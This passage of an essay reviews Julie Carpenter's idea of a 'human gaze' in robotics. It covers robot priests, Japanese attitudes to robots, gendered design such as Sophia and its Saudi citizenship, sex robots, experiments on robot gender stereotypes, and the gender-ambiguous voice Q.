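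Carpenter also mentions a robot priest at a Shinto shrine, but the best-known robot preacher in Japan, Mindar, is Buddhist. It has given sermons since 2019 at Kodaiji, a temple in Kyoto, in the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. In 2023, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues reported that visitors to a Buddhist temple with a robot preacher found it less credible than a human one. People who heard the robot also showed less religious commitment. The researchers got similar results in a Taoist temple, where they randomly assigned people to hear a robot or a human. A familiar religious form may help a temple accept a robot, but it doesn't give the robot a priest's authority.

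Religious feeling also appears in fiction that isn't obviously religious. In *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, Geraci compares characters' mixed fear and attraction towards intelligent machines with the numinous. The theologian Rudolf Otto used this term in 1917 for the dread of a wholly other God together with the allure of God's grace. If Geraci is right, Western audiences, including many people who would never pray with a robot, also bring religious ideas to robots.

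Carpenter uses the golem to ask what makers owe to the things they make. In the best-known version of the legend, a rabbi in Prague makes a man out of clay to protect the Jewish community, and in some tellings he has to deactivate it when it becomes dangerous. She is interested in stewardship, which includes caring for a creation as well as not harming it.

The comparison with the golem works best if the maker's duty is owed to the people who depend on the robot. When the American company Embodied announced in late 2024 that it was closing, parents learned that Moxie, its robot companion for children, would probably stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Somebody had to explain this to the children, whatever one thinks about harming a robot. Unlike the rabbi in the legend, who remained responsible for his golem to the end, a company can go out of business.

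### Is Japan more receptive to robots?

Carpenter uses Japan to show how religion might change people's relations with robots, though she says she doesn't want to exoticise the country. Ishiguro told her that Japanese people regard the soul differently. She takes him to mean that everything is there on purpose, so people should look after the things around them. Even Japanese people who don't identify as Shinto or Buddhist, she adds, will probably have absorbed some of this. Americans, by contrast, often see technology as a problem or as something forced on them.

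Surveys give little support to the idea that Shinto and Buddhism make the Japanese more positive about robots. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey in which 467 people from seven countries answered 14 questions about negative attitudes to robots. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative. About half of the participants came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and most of the rest from universities, so none of the national groups was representative. Still, if Shinto and Buddhist ideas had a large effect, it is odd that the Americans were more positive than the Japanese.

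In 2009 Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university, using tests of automatic associations as well as direct questions. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more with humans and weapons more with robots. The researchers concluded that something other than attitudes probably explained why Japan had adopted so many robots. They suggested factors such as government policy and the structure of the economy, but also included history and religion as possible explanations.

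Anders Persson, Mikael Laaksoharju and Hiroshi Koga (2021) tested this explanation by asking people in Sweden and Japan about their attitudes to AI and social robots, and whether they believed that objects could have something like a spirit. They found no clear correlation between this belief and attitudes in either country. They also found no clear correlation between attitudes and how positively people thought popular culture portrayed AI, which also casts some doubt on Carpenter's thesis about fiction. Familiarity with AI and worry about unemployment were more closely related to attitudes.

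Carpenter could reply that if everybody in Japan absorbs Shinto ideas, comparing believers with non-believers won't reveal the effect of those ideas. That is a fair objection to the Swedish-Japanese study, but not to the comparisons between countries, where an influence on everybody should have appeared as a difference in the averages. Religion may still affect how Japanese people talk about robots, or which ones they find appropriate in a temple. An ageing population and decades of public money seem sufficient to explain Asimo.

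### Whether the concept explains or only names

Carpenter told Fellows that she hopes the human gaze "gives some language" to critical thinking about AI. It works quite well as language because it reminds a design team to ask where an idea came from, and it covers users as well as engineers, which many discussions of bias in technology do not.

The idea that fiction determines robot design is a problematic explanation because it can fit almost any robot. If a company builds a humanoid, its designers were following films, and if it builds something else, they may have been avoiding them. *Female Robot Caregivers, Doubles, and Companions* reports that many of the robot companions on sale are abstract shapes or gender neutral, and that one, ElliQ, isn't humanoid. That should count against the idea, unless someone can say in advance which stories lead to which shapes.

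Researchers could test the concept by collecting robots built for the same job in different countries, removing the logos and asking people who know those countries' stories and religions to match each robot to its origin. If they did no better than chance, that would suggest culture had little visible effect on the designs. Humanoids might well fail this test today, since Tesla's Optimus and its Chinese competitors look rather alike. But that result could also mean that shared culture shaped the designs, because engineers in both countries may have watched the same films.

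Scholars had described the loop between fiction and robotics before Carpenter. She adds testimony from the people who build robots and live with them, whereas DeFalco interprets two films and a novel. Carpenter's account could use the concept of affordance, which DeFalco uses and which comes from design, where it means what an object makes possible for a particular user. A chair affords sitting, but not to somebody who can't bend at the waist. A robot's stair-climbing legs or sensitive microphone affect what happens in a home whatever stories its owner grew up with, so a theory of the human gaze needs to account for them.

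## Gender in the design of humanlike machines

A machine has no sex, so somebody has to decide whether a robot will look and sound male, female or neither. In her Cyborg Goddess interview, Carpenter argued that robots often "reproduce the social status quo", because designers build in expectations that they and their customers already have. Her human gaze is closest to Mulvey's male gaze here, since the makers she has in mind are mostly men and many of their best-known robots resemble women. Hipólito, Winkle and Lie (2023) apply Mulvey's idea directly to robots in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. They want designers to consider both a robot's looks and its position relative to the people around it, which would include whether it gives or takes orders.

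### Wives, film stars and a newscaster

Carpenter told Fellows that male roboticists, in her own interviews and in older ones she quotes, say they modelled their female robots on a wife, a girlfriend, a film star or, in one case, a newscaster. They chose women they found attractive, and never an older woman. The newscaster is probably Ayako Fujii of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, whom Ishiguro copied in 2005. The humanities professor Julie Wosk covers many of the same machines in her book *Artificial Women* (2024). In the chapter *Female Robot Caregivers, Doubles, and Companions*, she similarly writes that the robots of Hanson and Ishiguro usually look like women in their twenties.

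"Never" is too strong. Riccio (2021), in *Sophia Robot*, describes Bina48, a talking head that Hanson's company modelled on a woman of 52. Thomas Riccio is a theatre professor who began writing characters for Hanson's robots in 2005 and later became the company's creative director. Bina48 is still a portrait of a wife, commissioned by her spouse, Martine Rothblatt. But its makers had to copy a particular person, whereas a designer who invents a character can choose any age and, on Carpenter's evidence, chooses youth.

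Hanson's male robots, by comparison, include likenesses of Albert Einstein and the novelist Philip K. Dick, neither of whom is famous for being handsome. A few celebrated robots can't show what most designers do, and many companion robots on sale have no obvious gender. Among the very humanlike ones, though, having interesting ideas was apparently enough for a man to be chosen as a model.

### Sophia

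Hanson Robotics first showed its robot Sophia to the public in March 2016, at a festival in Austin, Texas. According to the company's *FAQs*, Sophia's design drew on the people around David Hanson, including his wife, and on the bust of the Egyptian queen Nefertiti. Riccio also names Audrey Hepburn as an influence, and describes the character as an "unthreatening, engaging, young, beautiful white woman". Carpenter objects to the makeup and to the "highly feminized persona" on social media, where somebody writes as though Sophia were intelligent. Wosk noticed that the company's website once carried the question "Could You Fall in Love With This Robot?"

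Riccio thinks money explains much of this. Sophia earned $30,000 to $50,000 per appearance and at least $200,000 for a commercial, and clients expected "wholesome femaleness". Nothing inside the robot is gendered, so the same machine could be a man with a different face, voice and script. This supports Carpenter's claim that gender is a design decision. The roboticist's own taste is only part of the explanation, though, because even if Hanson sculpted a face he liked, clients then paid to have it on stage.

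Carpenter writes that Sophia was being "Wizard of Oz'd" in its talk-show appearances, a reference to the man behind the curtain. Hanson Robotics acknowledges that Sophia's prepared speeches combine scripted dialogue with AI supervised by a technician, but says the robot converses autonomously most of the time. Another company page, *Sophia*, describes the robot as a "hybrid human-AI intelligence" and a science fiction character.

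According to Riccio, about 90 per cent of Sophia's events were scripted at first. Later the robot could switch between a script and a chatbot that picked from many prepared answers, and it could hold a whole conversation in chatbot mode. Carpenter's description therefore fits many of the staged appearances but is too broad for Sophia in general. The company also exaggerates when it claims in its FAQs that Sophia knows which facial expression to use "without being programmed", since a 2017 script for a banking seminar contains stage directions such as "big smile" and "looks sad".

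### The Saudi citizenship

On 25 October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had made Sophia a citizen. In Carpenter's reading, the Saudis wanted to improve their reputation and Hanson Robotics wanted publicity. The kingdom could appear to welcome new technology and to honour women, as if a robot that looked like a woman could represent them. National Geographic called the move ironic, given the limited rights of Saudi women and migrant workers. Sophia spoke at the conference without a head covering, which Riccio says would have overheated its motors.

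Carpenter writes that the two sides decided on the citizenship together. Hanson Robotics says it was a surprise, and Riccio, who is quite critical of the company over this episode, agrees. Riccio only rejoined the company in 2018 and so may be repeating what colleagues said, but neither account suggests a joint plan.

The company chose to keep the citizenship, though. The women who wrote for Sophia objected strongly and unsuccessfully lobbied the company to give it back. Riccio connects the decision with the hope of investment. On the same day, Saudi Arabia had announced Neom, a $500 billion development zone where robots were eventually supposed to outnumber people.

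The citizenship had little substance. The following month, Quartz reported that the company was still waiting for formal papers and a discussion of what citizenship meant for a robot. Riccio says the citizenship never had legal status. Carpenter thinks it caused more controversy than either side expected, although both got some of the favourable attention they wanted.

Hanson Robotics says it used Sophia's citizenship to speak out about the treatment of women in the region, and Riccio reports that the writers added more emphatic lines about women's rights and racial equality. In one 2018 interview, they had Sophia remark that people were sometimes "more interested in asking me about women's rights than an actual woman". That is as good a criticism of the citizenship as any outsider's, and it came from the company's own writers. Because most of those writers were women, Carpenter's account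 of men building the women they find attractive fits Sophia's face much better than its lines.

### Sex robots

Carpenter's fifth chapter is called "Promises of sex robots", and much of this industry has consisted of promises. For example, Roxxxy, a talking sex robot that a New Jersey company demonstrated in 2010, never went into production, according to *A New Breed of Sex Robots and Sex Dolls*, the first chapter of Wosk's book.

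Carpenter had already written about the subject in "Deus Sex Machina: Loving Robot Sex Workers, and the Allure of an Insincere Kiss", a chapter in the 2017 collection *Robot Sex*. The subtitle suggests that somebody may enjoy the kiss, and even love the robot, without believing that the robot means anything by it.

In *Confronting Emerging New Technology*, a hostile review of the collection, McClelland (2017) quotes Carpenter calling the sex robot "the illusion of a human partner" but also describing such robots as sentient, with a point of view of their own. An illusion only needs to perform convincingly, but a sentient robot could suffer and might want to refuse, so making it a sex worker would raise questions about its consent that don't arise for a doll.

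McClelland doubted that real sex robots would arrive soon, because they would need human-level AI and would probably cost more than $3 million each. As late as 2022, the head of the doll maker Abyss Creations thought a ten-minute chat about golf would be difficult for his products, but any popular chatbot can now manage one. However, people can have that conversation, and a romance, with a chatbot that has no body, so better AI may not increase robot sales much.

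Wosk describes RealDolls, life-size silicone figures that Abyss Creations introduced in 1997. In 2018 the company added an app, Harmony, in which users initially picked ten personality traits from a list of sixteen. The traits included affectionate, cheerful, intellectual, jealous and insecure, and users could turn talkativeness down to zero. In 2022 about 80 per cent of RealDoll users identified as male. When asked about consent, the company's founder, Matt McMullen, said that he doesn't ask his toaster whether it wants to make toast.

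Wosk compares the makers to Pygmalion, the sculptor in Ovid who fell in love with his own statue, and sees the adjustable traits as a way of controlling women. This is persuasive about the talkativeness setting, but less so when she suggests that the company removed "imaginative" from the list because it was wary of giving artificial women too much freedom of thought. The company may have removed it because hardly anybody chose it. Similarly, Wosk thinks an insecure doll lets its owner feel patronising, whereas McMullen says that flaws make the dolls more human.

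Owners could help settle such questions, but *A methodological reckoning for the empirical study of sex dolls and sex robots* argues that methodological problems have narrowed research on the subject. Wosk does cite interviews by Kate Devlin and Chloé Locatelli, who concluded that emotional satisfaction matters to many customers at least as much as sex. That finding is closer to Carpenter's work on attachment than to the idea of a man ordering a perfect servant.

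Other writers agree about the stereotypes but not about the remedy. DeFalco's *What do sex robots want?* calls the looks of existing sex robots "remarkably conventional". According to Smith's *Review of Artificial Women*, Wosk doesn't oppose artificial women as such but wants real women to take a larger part in designing them. Danaher's *Building better sex robots* replies to critics who expect the machines to promote misogyny and might support a ban. Danaher would rather improve the robots, taking feminist pornography as a model.

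### What experiments have found about users

The fear that sex robots promote misogyny implies that gendered machines strengthen stereotypes in the people who use them. Interviews with roboticists can support the weaker claim that designers follow stereotypes, but they can't show how the machines affect users.

In 2008, a year before their article on gender, Carpenter and her colleagues presented a paper on what users expect of a humanoid robot in the home. In a better-known experiment from 2012, Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel showed 60 German students a picture of a robot head called Flobi with either short or long hair. The students rated the short-haired head as more assertive and the long-haired one as warmer. They also thought the short-haired robot was better suited to stereotypically male jobs, such as repairing equipment, and the long-haired one to housework and care.

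Strikingly, a change of hairstyle was enough to make students apply gender stereotypes to Flobi. But the students already held these stereotypes, and the experiment did not measure whether looking at Flobi strengthened them. They also had little besides the picture to go on. People who have seen how well their household robot does its job will probably pay less attention to its hair.

Later results are mixed. In 2015 Daniel Rea and colleagues looked for several common stereotypes in a user study, including the idea that female robots are better suited to household duties, and found no support for many of them. In 2020 De'Aira Bryant, Jason Borenstein and Ayanna Howard asked 150 people how far they would trust a Pepper robot to do various jobs. Whether the robot was given a male, female or neutral identity made no significant difference to trust, which depended more on how competent people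 thought the robot would be.

In a 2023 article, Giulia Perugia and Dominika Lisy reviewed 35 papers on robot gender, with a total of 3,902 participants. They concluded that a robot's gender has its strongest effect on stereotyping and does not affect how much people like or accept the robot. This weakens a common defence of female robots, that people find a female form less threatening. Sophia's writers put that defence in the robot's script.

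There is little direct evidence that robots change their users' stereotypes, and one of the few relevant experiments found a change for the better. In 2021, Katie Winkle and several colleagues showed schoolchildren videos of a female robot responding to sexist abuse. The videos raised the robot's credibility among girls and reduced gender bias among boys. If a robot can weaken a stereotype by contradicting it, a robot that always submits could presumably strengthen one. But an effect measured just after a video may not last, and showing that ordinary use causes harm would require following, for months, people who live with such robots.

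The robot's role may also matter more than its gender. Smith points to Wosk's discussion of the recorded female voices that warn pilots of danger. People often abuse female voice assistants, but pilots respect the cockpit voice and follow its warnings.

### Q and other ways to avoid the choice

Designers can also try to leave a machine's gender unclear. Carpenter helped to develop a voice called Q with Copenhagen Pride and the creative agency Virtue, and she calls it the first "gender-ambiguous voice user interface". Its makers recorded people of several gender identities and set the pitch between 145 and 175 hertz, where typical male and female voices overlap. They tested versions on more than 4,500 people. About half heard the chosen voice as neutral, and the rest were split almost evenly between hearing it as male and hearing it as female.

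Many listeners therefore still gave Q a gender. In 2020 Selina Sutton argued that such voices are ambiguous rather than genderless, which seems right. The ambiguity may be enough for Carpenter's purposes, because a voice that many people hear as a man's can't do much to spread the idea that assistants are women. In 2021 Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues compared male, female and ambiguous voices in an online experiment with 234 people. Participants stereotyped the assistants, but they trusted the ambiguous voice about as much as the others, so companies have little reason to think an ambiguous voice would put customers off.

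It is harder to keep a whole robot's gender ambiguous. In 2006 Hanson's company made Jules for a laboratory in Bristol, combining hundreds of male and female features in one face. Riccio's script had Jules introduce itself as an "Androgynoid" and say it was lonely being the only one, which made its gender more conspicuous than an ordinary robot's. Even ElliQ, a companion robot that looks like a table lamp, is named after a Norse goddess. Carpenter herself, while explaining robot gender to Fellows, called R2-D2 "he" and said she didn't know why. She also called Sophia "she", but defended that choice because the robot "has been officially very gendered".
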